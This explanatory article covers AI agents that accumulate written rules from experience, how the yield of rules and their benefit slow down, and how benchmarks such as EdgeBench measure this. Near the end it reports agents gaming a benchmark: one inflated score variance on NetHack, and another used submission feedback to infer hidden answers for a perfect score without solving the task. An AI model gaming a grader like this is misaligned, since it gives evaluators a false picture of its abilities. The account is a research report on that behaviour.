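# Diminishing returns when AI agents learn rules from experience, and how this compares with human practice

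## How an agent learns rules from experience, and what can slow down

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. At each step the model takes an action, such as searching a database, running code or writing to a customer, then reads the result and chooses what to do next. Some agents also write down lessons from their tasks and consult them on later ones. In several studies of such agents, the number of lessons and the performance gained from them both grow quickly at first and then more and more slowly. People's progress slows in a similar way when they practise a skill, and psychologists were measuring this in the nineteenth century.

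The language model inside such an agent, called its base model, normally keeps the weights (numerical parameters) set during its developer's training. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build their own skill libraries, attributes this to continual retraining being costly and complex. On a new task, the model can use only what its weights encode and the text that fits into its context window, which limits how much it can read at once. The agent therefore has to store what it learns as text outside the model, reading this text before it acts and adding to it afterwards.

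### The learning loop

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to decide on return requests. A customer wants to return in-ear headphones bought nine days ago, with the seal broken. The agent approves the request because the shop accepts returns for thirty days. A supervisor marks the decision as wrong because the shop never takes back opened in-ear headphones.

The request is a case, which is one task, question or working session from which the agent can learn. The supervisor's mark is the feedback. The agent then gives its base model the request, the wrong decision and the right one, and asks for a lesson. The model writes, "If the item is a pair of in-ear headphones and the seal is broken, then refuse the return." A short written lesson like this is a rule, which papers also call an experience, a principle, an insight or a skill.

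The agent then tests the rule by handling the same request again with the rule in its prompt. If it now refuses the return, the rule counts as a validated rule. If it approves the return again, perhaps because the model wrote something as vague as "check the policy carefully", the rule is discarded. A validated rule is added to the stored collection, called the rule library, unless the library already contains the same rule in other words. When a later request arrives, a search finds the few stored rules that most resemble it and adds them to the model's prompt.

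A week later the agent wrongly accepts an opened electric toothbrush and writes a second rule. It can store this rule beside the first or merge the two into a broader one: if an item touches the body and its seal is broken, then refuse the return.

### Tuning-free rule accumulation

*Failures Pave the Way* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2023) introduced an early form of this loop, called tuning-free rule accumulation because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model answers questions one at a time and receives the right answer after each attempt. After a mistake, it explains why the right answer is right, shortens the explanation and rewrites it as one or more "if …, then …" rules. The method tests each rule on the question the model just got wrong and keeps only the rules that correct the answer. If none does, the method adds the question to a pool of uncorrected mistakes, looks there for similar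 questions and asks the model for rules that cover the whole group. These rules must pass the same test. Agent Hospital, a simulated hospital whose doctors are agents, uses a similar retest to decide which rules to keep.

For each new rule, the method finds the stored rules closest in meaning and asks the model whether the new rule is identical to or contradicts any of them. If so, the new rule replaces the old one, because users' requirements may have changed. The library holds at most 100 rules, and when it exceeds that limit, the method removes the rule that has gone unused longest. A keyword search fetches the three best-matching rules for each question.

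On seven sets of questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 91.6% with learned rules. Asking the model to reason step by step without any rules gave 85.3%. After 700 questions, the agent made roughly 40% fewer mistakes than the model alone. Removing the cap on the number of rules in the library lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 4.5 percentage points on all three question sets where Yang and colleagues tried it, although the cap had removed only 10, 39 and 15 rules.

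An obvious weakness of the test is that a rule can fix the question it came from and still mislead the agent on the next one. Yang and colleagues found such a rule in a set of tweets. Under this rule, a tweet without the hashtag #NOT or similar markers was not ironic, and the agent applied it more than 50 times. They judged the overall harm from flawed rules to be minimal.

### Library size, yield and performance

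Three different quantities are easy to confuse. Library size is the number of rules the library holds at a given moment. Yield per case is the average number of new validated rules that one more case adds. Performance on new cases is how well the agent handles them, for instance the share of new return requests it decides correctly.

Once an agent can remove rules, the size of its library changes from one case to the next by the yield minus the removals. A library at its cap therefore stops growing even while the agent writes good new rules every day. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes a system that also trains its controlling policy. The system created about 63 skills over a run but settled at 11, and its library held the same 11 at step 195 and at step 250.

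A rule library can also shrink while the agent's performance improves. When the shop's agent merges its headphone rule and its toothbrush rule, the library goes from two rules to one, but the agent can now decide correctly about opened earplugs, which neither old rule covered. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an agent that made 100 attempts at each of ten machine-learning competitions. With the model gpt-oss-120b, deleting every lesson that the agent had ignored for five attempts in a row left 31 lessons at the end of the run, compared with 312 without deletion. The agent scored 73.8 with deletion and 70.5 without, on a scale where 100 marks the gold-medal threshold. With two stronger models, the advantage shrank to between 1 and 2 percent. These scores measure progress on a competition the agent had already attempted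 many times, so they are only indirect evidence about new cases.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, ran the model GPT-5.6 Sol through a sequence of 400 software-repair tasks with several memory systems, and at intervals tested each system on 50 tasks outside the sequence. Two older systems helped at first, but their success rates later fell below that of the same model with no memory, while their stores grew to 270 and 665 entries. Hippo, which merges overlapping entries and writes out when each one applies, held 83 entries at that point and solved 82% of the unseen tasks, 22 points more than the better of the two older systems. Hippo also makes several attempts at each task and compares them, but a version that could only add entries scored 16 points lower than the full system, so much of the difference comes from revising and deleting entries.

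A library of rules can also grow with almost no effect on new cases. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid categories behind meaningless labels. In one task, flights in "review queue B8" do not count towards a total, and B8 stands for the founding members of Star Alliance. After a correction about Thai Airways, an agent can note the airline as one more exception or work out the category. The ACE method, running on GPT-6-Luna, mostly added exceptions. It passed 95% of the practice levels but solved only 8% of the test inputs that contained members it had not seen. On the stronger GPT-6-Sol, the same method inferred many of the categories and solved about 60% of those inputs, so the low score on Luna was due more to what the base model wrote down than to the method.

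### An accounting identity for the yield

For an agent that learns only from its failures, the yield per case is a product of four numbers:

**yield per case = failure rate × share of failures that produce a rule × share of those rules that pass the test × share of the passing rules that are not duplicates**

Each share counts only what survived the step before, so the equation is true by definition for any agent and any task. It does not explain a slowdown, but it narrows down where to look for one. Here are invented figures for the shop:

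| | Requests 1–100 | Requests 901–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share of failures that produce a rule | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Share of rules that pass the test | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Share of passing rules that are not duplicates | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Yield per case | 0.216 | 0.016 |

In the first hundred requests the agent fails 40 times and writes 36 rules, of which 27 pass and about 22 are new. In the last hundred it fails 10 times and writes 8 rules, of which 4 pass and between one and two are new. The number of new rules has fallen by a factor of 13.5 (4 × 1.125 × 1.5 × 2). These four terms are the declines in failures, rules written per failure, the share of rules that pass, and the share of passing rules that are new. Halving any one of these quantities halves the number of new rules, and if any one is zero, the agent gains none.

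Whether a fall in yield is good or bad depends on the row. A lower failure rate means that the rules are working. A lower pass rate suggests that short rules cannot fix the remaining failures. More duplicates may mean that the agent keeps failing on requests for which it already has a rule, because the search did not find the rule or the model did not follow it. Chance also contributes, since common kinds of request turn up early and later requests mostly repeat them.

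These factors vary across published experiments. *Regimes* (2026) follows 44 candidate improvements to an agent through a series of checks. One failed an automatic inspection, 27 failed a test on the cases used for development, two failed on held-out cases, and the other 14 (32%) passed. Qiu and colleagues tested Training-Free GRPO, a method that extracts lessons only when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail. In their experiments, its attempts at any given task all had the same outcome, so the second factor was zero and the library stayed empty with both base models.

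The published numbers for tuning-free rule accumulation allow a rough estimate of the yield. If the three question sets would have ended with 110, 139 and 115 rules without the cap (the 100 allowed plus those removed), the yield was between 0.06 and 0.12 rules per question. The accuracy figures imply about 106, 137 and 99 mistakes on the same sets, which is close to one lasting rule per mistake. The second factor is here an average number of rules per mistake, and it can exceed one because one mistake can produce several rules. The average yield in that system was therefore nearly equal to the failure rate.

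The identity needs a second term once an agent also learns from its successes:

**yield per case = (failure rate × its three shares) + (success rate × its own three shares)**

As the agent improves, the first term shrinks and the success rate in the second term grows. A falling failure rate can then no longer bring the total to zero, so the slowdown has to come from the other shares, mainly from duplicates. The retest is also no longer good evidence for the rule, because the agent had already solved the case without it.

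Systems that learn from successes deal with this in different ways. *AutoManual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts each episode into direct success, success after errors, or failure, and gives the model different instructions for each. One agent writes and updates the rules, and another merges or deletes them once their number passes a maximum. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does not use the test. Its agent judges for itself whether it succeeded, with 73% accuracy on one set of shopping tasks, and adds every lesson to the store. On those tasks the success rate was 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. In the comparison by Song and colleagues, ReasoningBank reached 665 entries, or about 1.7 per task. With no test and no check for duplicates, this count mostly reflects how many tasks the agent has seen.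 Hippo also learns from attempts that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, so its failure rate in the identity has to include those attempts.

### The shapes of learning curves

A learning curve plots performance or knowledge against the amount of experience. In the formulas below, n is the number of cases, C is a ceiling, and the other letters are positive constants that differ from row to row.

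| Shape | Formula | Pattern | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | C − a·e^(−γn) | Each case closes the same fraction of the remaining gap | C |
| Power law, for a closing gap | C − a·n^(−b) | Each doubling of n shrinks the gap by the same factor | C |
| Power law, for a growing count | a·n^b, with b below 1 | Each doubling of n multiplies the total by the same factor | None |
| Logarithmic | a + b·ln n | Each doubling of n adds the same amount | None |
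| Logistic | C / (1 + e^(−k(n − m))) | Slow start, fastest growth at n = m, then slow again | C |

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives three of these shapes from the gain that one more trial brings. L is the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation. For an agent with a rule library, this is its coverage, the chance that it has a working rule for the next type of case. If the gain is proportional to what is still missing, 1 − L, the curve is exponential. If the gain is proportional to L × (1 − L), so that existing knowledge helps the learner acquire more, the curve is logistic. If it is proportional to a higher power of 1 − L, the last gaps close disproportionately slowly and the curve is a power law. Novikov also warns that a change of scale can turn an exponential curve into a logistic one, for instance when researchers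 plot speed instead of time or score answers only as right or wrong.

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of machine-learning research, reports that a power law with an offset often fits learning curves best, though some studies found exponential curves. The review adds that a formula with no upper limit must eventually fail for any bounded measure. Unlike a count of rules, accuracy has an upper limit of 100%, so a logarithmic curve can describe it only over a limited range.

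Different growth curves are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose three hypothetical libraries each hold 20 rules after 100 cases. The first grows exponentially towards a ceiling of 40 rules, the second grows with the square root of the number of cases, and the third gains 8 rules each time the number of cases doubles. They hold 30, 28 and 28 rules respectively after 200 cases, and 38, 40 and 36 after 400. The difference is plain only at 3,200 cases, when they hold 40, 113 and 60.

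## Counts of validated rules in controlled experiments

In *Agent Hospital*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) built a simulated hospital in which language models play the patients, nurses and doctors, and they counted the rules that a doctor agent gathered there. A model receives a disease and reference material about it, then invents a matching patient with an age, medical history, symptoms and test results. Because the disease comes first, every patient has a known correct diagnosis. The doctor agent therefore gets feedback each time, whereas human doctors often never hear whether a treatment worked.

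The doctor agent decides which examination to order, which disease to diagnose and which treatment to recommend. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, the agent chose among 16 examinations, 8 diagnoses and 3 treatments. All eight diseases were respiratory, including the common cold, two types of influenza, asthma and COVID-19.

### Rules and mistakes in the simulated hospital

The learning method, MedAgent-Zero, accumulates rules without tuning the model and also stores past cases. Before each decision, the agent reads the most similar cases and the most relevant rules. If the decision is right, the method saves the whole case as a worked example in a separate case base. If it is wrong, the agent sees the right decision and writes a principle, which the method adds to the rule library only if it corrects the decision on the same patient.

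Every rule therefore requires one mistake, and some mistakes yield no rule because the principle fails on the retry. When Li and colleagues plotted the running totals of mistakes and validated rules, the curve for rules always lay below the curve for mistakes. The gap between them is the number of mistakes that produced no validated rule.

The first version has these plots for 10,000 patients. Their vertical axes run to about 1,500 for examination, 600 for diagnosis and 2,500 for treatment. So the agent was wrong about at most roughly 15%, 6% and 25% of the patients, and it gained fewer rules than that. It apparently made the most mistakes in treatment, although treatment had the fewest options.

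A later version follows examination and diagnosis in the respiratory department for 50,000 patients. The number of validated rules for each task kept rising, but more and more slowly. Li and colleagues concluded that new valid rules became harder to find as the run went on, and they compared this with human learning. They also noticed a slight change of trend at around 30,000 patients and suspected that OpenAI had updated the base model during the run.

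### Fewer mistakes, fewer rules

MedAgent-Zero learns rules only from mistakes, so the number of rules it adds per case falls in proportion to its failure rate, even if later mistakes are as instructive as the first. The flattening of the rule curve therefore does not show that rules became harder to write.

Li and colleagues tested the respiratory doctor on 200 separate patients before and after it had treated 20,000. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 97% in examination and from 63.5% to 92% in diagnosis, so its failure rate fell by factors of 13 and 4.6. If rules had stayed equally easy to find, with half of all mistakes leading to a validated one, the drop in mistakes alone would have cut the number of new rules per thousand patients from about 195 to 15 in examination and from about 183 to 40 in diagnosis.

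A falling number of rules per mistake would support the explanation that Li and colleagues prefer, but they discuss only the falling number per patient. They do report that examination produced more validated rules than diagnosis from fewer mistakes, which they attribute to diagnosis being more complex. This makes it plausible that the harder mistakes left at the end of a run also yield fewer rules, although it compares two tasks rather than earlier and later mistakes.

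The growing case base also helped make mistakes rarer. It gains a worked example with every success, so at 95% accuracy a thousand patients add 950 examples and at most 50 rules. An agent that finds a nearly identical past patient may need no rule, so the rule library in such a system would stop growing even if its rules were useless. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the agent did best with both cases and rules, and the rules seemed to contribute somewhat more.

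Diagnostic accuracy followed a similar curve. In the respiratory department it started at around 66%, climbed steeply over the first 10,000 patients, and then rose more slowly but steadily up to 50,000. In cardiology and nephrology the steepest rise ended after 2,000 patients. Accuracy in cardiology also dropped markedly between 12,000 and 14,000 patients, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agent had picked up some unhelpful rules. Across all 21 clinical departments, 20,000 patients per department raised accuracy from 66.1% to 98.8% in examination and from 77.0% to 95.3% in diagnosis. An agent with 98.8% accuracy makes a mistake, and so gets a chance to learn a new examination rule, about once every 80 patients.

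### Repeated passes over the same questions

Agent Hospital generates a new patient for every case, but other studies have the agent go through a fixed set of questions several times. Each full pass is called an epoch. *FLEX* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems.

In FLEX, one model attempts a problem and another acts as critic. The critic compares a failed attempt with the right answer, identifies the cause of the failure and turns it into general advice for the first model's next attempt. This repeats until the first model solves the problem or reaches a fixed number of attempts. An updater then adds the resulting lessons to the library, dropping duplicates and merging similar ones. Lessons from correct solutions go into a "golden" zone, and descriptions of failures go into a "warning" zone. A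 warning can enter the library without having helped correct a failure, so the library's size is not strictly a count of validated rules.

The library held 1,001 entries after the first epoch and 1,904 after the fifth. Cai and colleagues give the growth in the second and fifth epochs, which leaves 263 entries for the two in between:

| Epoch | Entries added | Library size at the end |
|---|---|---|
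| 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 576 | 1,577 |
| 3 and 4 together | 263 | 1,840 |
| 5 | 64 | 1,904 |

The library grew most in its first epoch, so a curve that slows from the start fits the numbers better than the logistic-like growth they describe, though five points are too few to choose a formula with confidence.

Between the first epoch and the fifth, the agent's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 94.2% on the training problems, which the lessons came from, but only from 81.3% to 83.3% on unseen test problems. The 903 later entries removed about two thirds of the remaining failures on the training problems and about a tenth of those on the test problems. Most of these entries seem to have helped little with problems other than the one they came from.

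The test scores show diminishing returns only when measured from the score of the agent workflow without a library. GPT-3.5 scored 78.5% in that workflow. The first 1,001 entries added 2.8 points and the next 903 added two, so the gain per entry fell slightly. GPT-3.5 without any agent workflow scored 80.8%. Measured from that score, the first 1,001 entries added only half a point, so the gain per entry rose, though all of these differences are small.

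Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMR*, found the same flattening in a system that answers medical exam questions. A planner picks the relevant specialties, an agent for each specialty analyses the question, and a summary agent chooses the answer. A collector then compares the answer with the correct one and records what went right or wrong as a general principle, a pattern of reasoning and a concrete case. A new entry is added to the library if its similarity in meaning to the nearest stored entry is below 0.85, where 1 means identical. Otherwise a model merges it with the stored ones or drops it. EMR never retries the question, so the size of its library is a count of distinct lessons, not validated rules.

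Shi and colleagues ran EMR with the small open model Qwen3-8B for five epochs on half of the MedQA questions and tested it on the other half. The library of lessons and test accuracy both grew fastest in the early epochs, then the library's growth slowed and accuracy levelled off. The system scored 81.0% with the full library and 74.3% without one. Shi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the agent finding the most valuable lessons early, so that later epochs add mostly redundant or marginal ones.

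If that is right, a small part of the library should provide most of the benefit. Shi and colleagues also tested the system with only part of its library, on MedQA and on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical exams:

| Share of the library kept | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 72.1% |
| 10% | 76.3% | 74.7% |
| 20% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| All | 81.0% | 78.8% |

The MedQA score without a library is a point higher here than in their main comparison. A fifth of the library brought half of the gain on MedMCQA, which fits their explanation, but only a quarter of the gain on MedQA, where the benefit was nearly proportional to size. A thinned library differs somewhat from an early one because five epochs of merging have already shaped its entries. Still, the MedQA figures are evidence against the idea that most of the library is redundant.

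### New cases and repeated cases

An agent that keeps practicing on the same questions is bound to learn new rules more slowly. Suppose the online shop's agent went through the same 1,000 return requests five times. On the first pass, it would write its rule about opened headphones. On the second, it would find that rule and decide correctly, leaving nothing more to learn from that request. By the fifth pass, it would still get wrong only the requests it had failed to learn from four times already. Its rule library would hardly grow, even if the next day's customers brought new problems.

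The FLEX figures fit this description. In the fifth epoch, when the library had almost stopped growing, the agent failed about 6% of the training problems but still failed 17% of the test problems. It had few failures left to learn from in the training set, but new school arithmetic problems would have given it nearly three times as many. It is less certain how much the agent would have gained from them, because the existing entries helped little on the test set.

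In FLEX, too, running out of failures explains only part of the decline in new entries. The failure rate on the training problems fell by a factor of 3.2 between the first epoch and the fifth, while the number of entries added per epoch fell by a factor of 9 between the second and the fifth. The remaining factor of almost 3 must have another cause. FLEX also learns from successes, and solving the same problem again will mostly produce a lesson that the updater already has.

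In EMR, a library built from MedQA raised the score on MedMCQA by 3.5 points, while MedMCQA's own library raised it by 7.5. On MedQA, the MedMCQA library added 3.2 points and MedQA's own library added 6.7. So about half of the benefit carried over to another country's exam, and the rest depended on having practised the same kind of question. This is a much better result for rule learning than the one in FLEX, although the comparison is rough because EMR's own-exam scores come from unseen questions, whereas the large gain in FLEX was on the training problems.

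Agent Hospital avoids repeated cases, but its new patients closely resemble earlier ones. In the first version, Li and colleagues spread 10,000 patients evenly over eight diseases and three levels of severity, or about 417 patients for each of the 24 combinations. After 240 patients, the agent had met each combination about ten times, and later patients differed from earlier ones only in details. The later version covers 339 diseases in 21 departments, an average of about 16 per department, so 20,000 patients in one department would still average more than 1,200 per disease.

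In a real clinic, a few diseases are common and many more are rare, so a doctor can meet an unfamiliar one after years of work. An even spread of cases over a short list of diseases removes these late encounters, which makes the curve flatten sooner. It also rules out lack of exposure as an explanation for the mistakes that remained. If an agent has treated hundreds of patients with severe influenza B and misdiagnoses the next one, either the diseases look too much alike, the right rule does not exist, or the agent did not find it or did not follow it.

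### Libraries written by other models

Two agents can learn from the same cases and end up with libraries of different value. Cai and colleagues tested this by giving one model the library that another had written. In the most informative task, the model was given a molecule and had to name the substances from which a chemist could make it in one step. Each model learned from 50 examples and was tested on 100 molecules, so one percentage point is one molecule.

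| Model taking the test | No library | GPT-5's library | Gemini 2.5 Pro's library | Claude Sonnet 4.5's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 16% | 18% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 28% | 30% | 30% |

Every library helped every model. Gemini gained 6 points from its own library and 11 from Claude's. Claude did as well with Gemini's library as with its own, although Gemini was much weaker at chemistry. Stronger models did not always write more useful libraries, since Claude's helped GPT-5 less than the others did. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 50.0% without a library, 63.3% with its own and 66.7% with one written by DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. The last two scores differ by one problem.

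Cai and colleagues infer that the entries record general strategies rather than one model's quirks. The direction of the results supports this inference, since corrections to one model's peculiar mistakes should do little to help another. The ranking of the libraries is less reliable because the tests were so small.

The EMR results are similar and are based on many more questions. Qwen3-8B scored 81.0% on MedQA with its own library and 83.9% with one written by GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 86.2% to 92.5% with the library of the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and to 94.5% with GPT-4o's.

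Qwen3-8B's accuracy levelled off after a few epochs, but with rules from another author the same model scored almost three points higher, with no change to its weights. The plateau was therefore below the best accuracy that rules could give it, partly because a small model can extract only so much from its own attempts. When Shi and colleagues put more specialist agents on each question, the library grew considerably, although accuracy soon stopped improving. The number of lessons drawn from a fixed set of cases therefore also depends on the agents that study them.

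### How much a retry proves

In MedAgent-Zero, a rule counts as validated once the agent passes a single retry of the case that produced it. The agent writes the rule after seeing the correct answer, so the easiest way to pass is to put that answer in the rule. The first version of the *Agent Hospital* paper includes an example of a stored rule that does this. A rule such as "if the patient has these symptoms, diagnose influenza B" will nearly always pass, whether or not the symptoms distinguish influenza B from influenza A, because the retry tests only whether the agent can read and follow the rule.

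A rule can also pass validation by luck. If a rule conveys only that the first decision was wrong, and the agent guesses among the remaining options, the rule would pass one retry in two for treatment, one in seven for diagnosis and one in fifteen for examination. Language models also vary from one attempt to the next, so an agent may get a borderline case right the second time with no help. MedAgent-Zero lacks the obvious control, which is to retry the case without the new rule and see how often the agent corrects itself anyway.

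The retry also cannot detect a wrong answer key. Li and colleagues print the complete record of one generated patient whose official diagnosis is a severe common cold, although the record includes a total loss of smell and taste, ground-glass opacities on the lung scan and a positive nucleic acid test for SARS-CoV-2. A doctor agent that diagnosed COVID-19 would be marked wrong. It would then have to write a rule for diagnosing such patients with a cold, and the rule would be validated as soon as the agent followed it. The later version describes a quality-control agent that checks generated patients against the medical reference material. Each such error adds to both curves, though one faulty record does not show how common these errors were.

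If nearly any principle can pass validation, the number of validated rules is roughly a fixed share of the number of mistakes. The rule curve then flattens because the agent makes fewer mistakes, and it provides almost no information beyond the error curve about whether good rules are running out.

The later version adds a harder test, trying each principle on questions drawn from medical documents and discarding any that leads to a wrong diagnosis. The agent also judges whether the rules it retrieves for a patient are helpful before using them. These steps address the main weakness, because a rule now has to work on a case other than the one it came from.

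EMR allows an estimate of how much a lax entry test lowers accuracy. When Shi and colleagues mixed 40% irrelevant or low-quality entries into the library, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.4% on MedQA and from 78.8% to 75.0% on MedMCQA. The drop on MedMCQA cancels more than half of the library's gain. But a strict test that kept only rules backed by a successful retry would also lower accuracy. It would exclude EMR's warnings, which describe failures and have never fixed a case, and without them the MedQA score also fell to 78.4%.

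MedQA gives better evidence for the hospital's rules because its questions come from outside the simulation. On the full set, GPT-3.5 scored 64.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 74.3% with the two stores the doctor agents had built up. GPT-4o scored 90.4% and 92.2%. The stores therefore helped outside the simulation, and they helped the weaker model much more. The rules learned from patients account for only part of these gains, because the doctor agents had also turned medical texts into practice questions and saved them in the case base.

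## Performance curves as experience grows

The size of a rule library is a poor guide to how well its agent performs, and several research teams have measured performance directly. The largest set of measurements is in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from Seed, ByteDance's AI research group. It tracks an agent's score as the agent works on one difficult task for at least twelve hours.

### Twelve hours on one task

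The benchmark has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimization, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. A human expert would need about 57 hours for an average task. In one task, the agent is given the raw detector data and has to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves.

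The agent can run its own tests any number of times. It can also submit its work to a judge program, which checks the work against hidden criteria and returns a score or a diagnosis. No rule library carries over between tasks, so whatever the agent learns during a run is in its context window or the files it has written.

The researchers ran five models three times on each task. With some longer runs and side experiments, this came to about 38,000 hours of agent work. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

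| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | Share of the 12-hour score reached by 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 | 75% |

Opus 4.8 gained 39.0 points in the first two hours, 6.7 in the next two and 5.6 in the remaining eight.

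Part of this slowdown follows from how the score is defined. It is the best result so far, so it cannot fall, and it cannot exceed 100, so even an ideal learner's curve must eventually flatten. When and at what level the curve flattens is more informative. Opus 4.8 was already slowing sharply at about half of the possible points.

Scores from the first two hours also reflect what the model could already do before it learned anything from the task. On the gravitational-wave task, the first valid submission scored 42.8, and the best score after twelve hours was 67.0. An average that starts from zero counts the first 42.8 points as progress, which makes the early part of the curve steeper than learning alone would make it.

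The curves also track elapsed time rather than the number of cases. A whole run is one case in the sense used for rule libraries, and an hour of it can contain one slow experiment or twenty quick submissions. The curves therefore measure what an agent gains from more time on the same problem, which is only indirect evidence of how much a doctor agent would learn from its next patient.

### The fitted curve and its ceiling

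The researchers fitted the average scores with this formula:

**S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)**

Here t is the elapsed time and S(t) is the best score so far. Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and tmid is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling. The exponent β sets how abruptly the score rises. If β is 1, the agent takes nine times as long to reach three quarters of the ceiling as to reach one quarter, and if β is 2, three times as long. The researchers call the formula a log-sigmoid because it is the logistic curve with the logarithm of time in place of the number of cases.

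Fitting the three constants to Opus 4.8's scores at 2, 4 and 12 hours gives a ceiling of about 54 points, a tmid of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.05. The resulting curve comes within 0.3 points of the scores at 6, 8 and 10 hours. If it continued to hold, another twelve hours would add less than two points.

With these values, the curve is S-shaped only on a logarithmic time axis. On a linear axis, it slows almost from the start. Each doubling of time roughly halves the gap to the ceiling, from 15 points at two hours to 9 at four and 5 at eight. Late in the run, the gap shrinks nearly as a power law. Opus 4.8 gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours, so its average score was close to a plateau.

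GLM-5.1 gained 4.4 points between two and four hours and 4.5 between four and eight. It gained less per hour as time went on, but about the same amount with each doubling of the time, as on a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling. Log-sigmoid curves with ceilings of 55 and 100 both fit its six published scores to within about a quarter of a point. Twelve hours is therefore too short to tell where this model's curve will level off, or whether it will do so below the maximum score.

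*EdgeBench* emphasizes that the curve fits closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of at least 0.997 for all five models. The same formula fits each of the six task groups, although scores differ widely between them. After twelve hours, Opus 4.8 had 67.4 points in software engineering and 36.5 in optimization. In longer runs, R² stayed above 0.99 for four models over 28 hours on 80 tasks and for two models over 72 hours on 18 tasks.

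A high R² is weak evidence for one formula over another, though, because several curves can follow the same smooth rise. The researchers compared five of them by their typical error in points:

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Logarithmic, without a ceiling | 0.717 |

All four curves with a ceiling fit clearly better than the logarithmic one, which has one fewer adjustable constant. The four fits differ by only about a hundredth of a point. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell the four apart from the data. They prefer the log-sigmoid because they can derive it from a model in which each solved part of a task helps the agent solve others. The Weibull curve naturally describes repeated independent attempts with no learning, so its good fit means that the shape alone cannot show that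 an agent is learning.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar warning for reinforcement learning, a form of training that does change a model's weights. A log-sigmoid curve and a logarithmic curve both fit the data with an average R² above 0.99. The plateau usually appears only beyond the computing budget of most training runs, so an excellent fit to the earlier part of the curve doesn't establish where performance will level off.

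Forecasting later scores tests a curve more strictly than fitting it to known ones. *EdgeBench* fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the run, with a typical error below one point for every model. These errors are less impressive than they sound because the scores changed so little in that time. Opus 4.8 rose by about three points, and a forecast of no change would have missed by about two. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was off partly because the service had more outages after the sixth hour. All the forecasts covered less than one doubling of the elapsed time. In reinforcement learning, too, predictions were reliable up to about twice the computing power for mathematics and for the average across subjects, but less reliable for coding and planning.

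*EdgeBench* describes the ceiling as the score an agent can attain within the period studied. With much more time, an agent might find approaches that were out of reach before, which would raise the ceiling.

### Smooth averages of uneven runs

The curve is smooth only when averaged over many tasks. Single runs have long flat stretches and sudden jumps, and a submission sometimes scores lower than an earlier one. The fitting error shrinks steadily as the researchers average over more tasks.

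In the gravitational-wave run with GPT-5.5, for example, the agent submitted 224 times, and only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. It first built a program that produced all the required outputs, then improved how the program isolated the signal, which brought the score to 52.3 after four hours. In the fifth hour, it noticed that the largest remaining error was in the speed and separation of the two black holes. It recalibrated its physical model, and the score rose to 59.7. Later it corrected the waveform from one of the two detectors and reached 67.0.

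More than half of the improvement over the first submission came after the fourth hour. The score leveled off in the last half hour, but returns did not decline steadily before that. Progress depended on when the agent identified the next important error.

The average score across tasks can rise more and more slowly even if progress on most individual tasks does not slow down. Suppose scores on half of the tasks rise at a constant rate and finish after two hours, while scores on the other half rise at a constant rate for twelve. The average climbs quickly at first and slowly afterwards, although no agent slows down before finishing. The log-sigmoid derivation assumes that tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, and *EdgeBench* notes that if they do not, fast tasks may dominate the early part of the curve and slow tasks the later part. The slowdown in the average therefore does not show that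 a typical run slows down in the same way.

### Learning, luck and unfinished work

A best-so-far score rises with the number of attempts even if the agent learns nothing, just as the highest of ten dice rolls tends to be higher than the first. During the benchmark's development, one agent playing the dungeon game NetHack deliberately made its results more variable. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, and its average was 484. In a fluid dynamics task, another agent used the errors reported for more than 400 submissions to calculate the hidden answers, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers revised or excluded the tasks in which they found such strategies.

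To separate learning from luck, one experiment gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, the agent worked without interruption. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best result counted. The uninterrupted runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1.

The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that agents build on their earlier work. It is less clear that they learned general lessons, because a restart also deletes the half-finished program. A software engineer who lost all her files every two hours would do worse even if she remembered every lesson. Giving each new attempt the notes from the previous one but not its files would separate the two effects.

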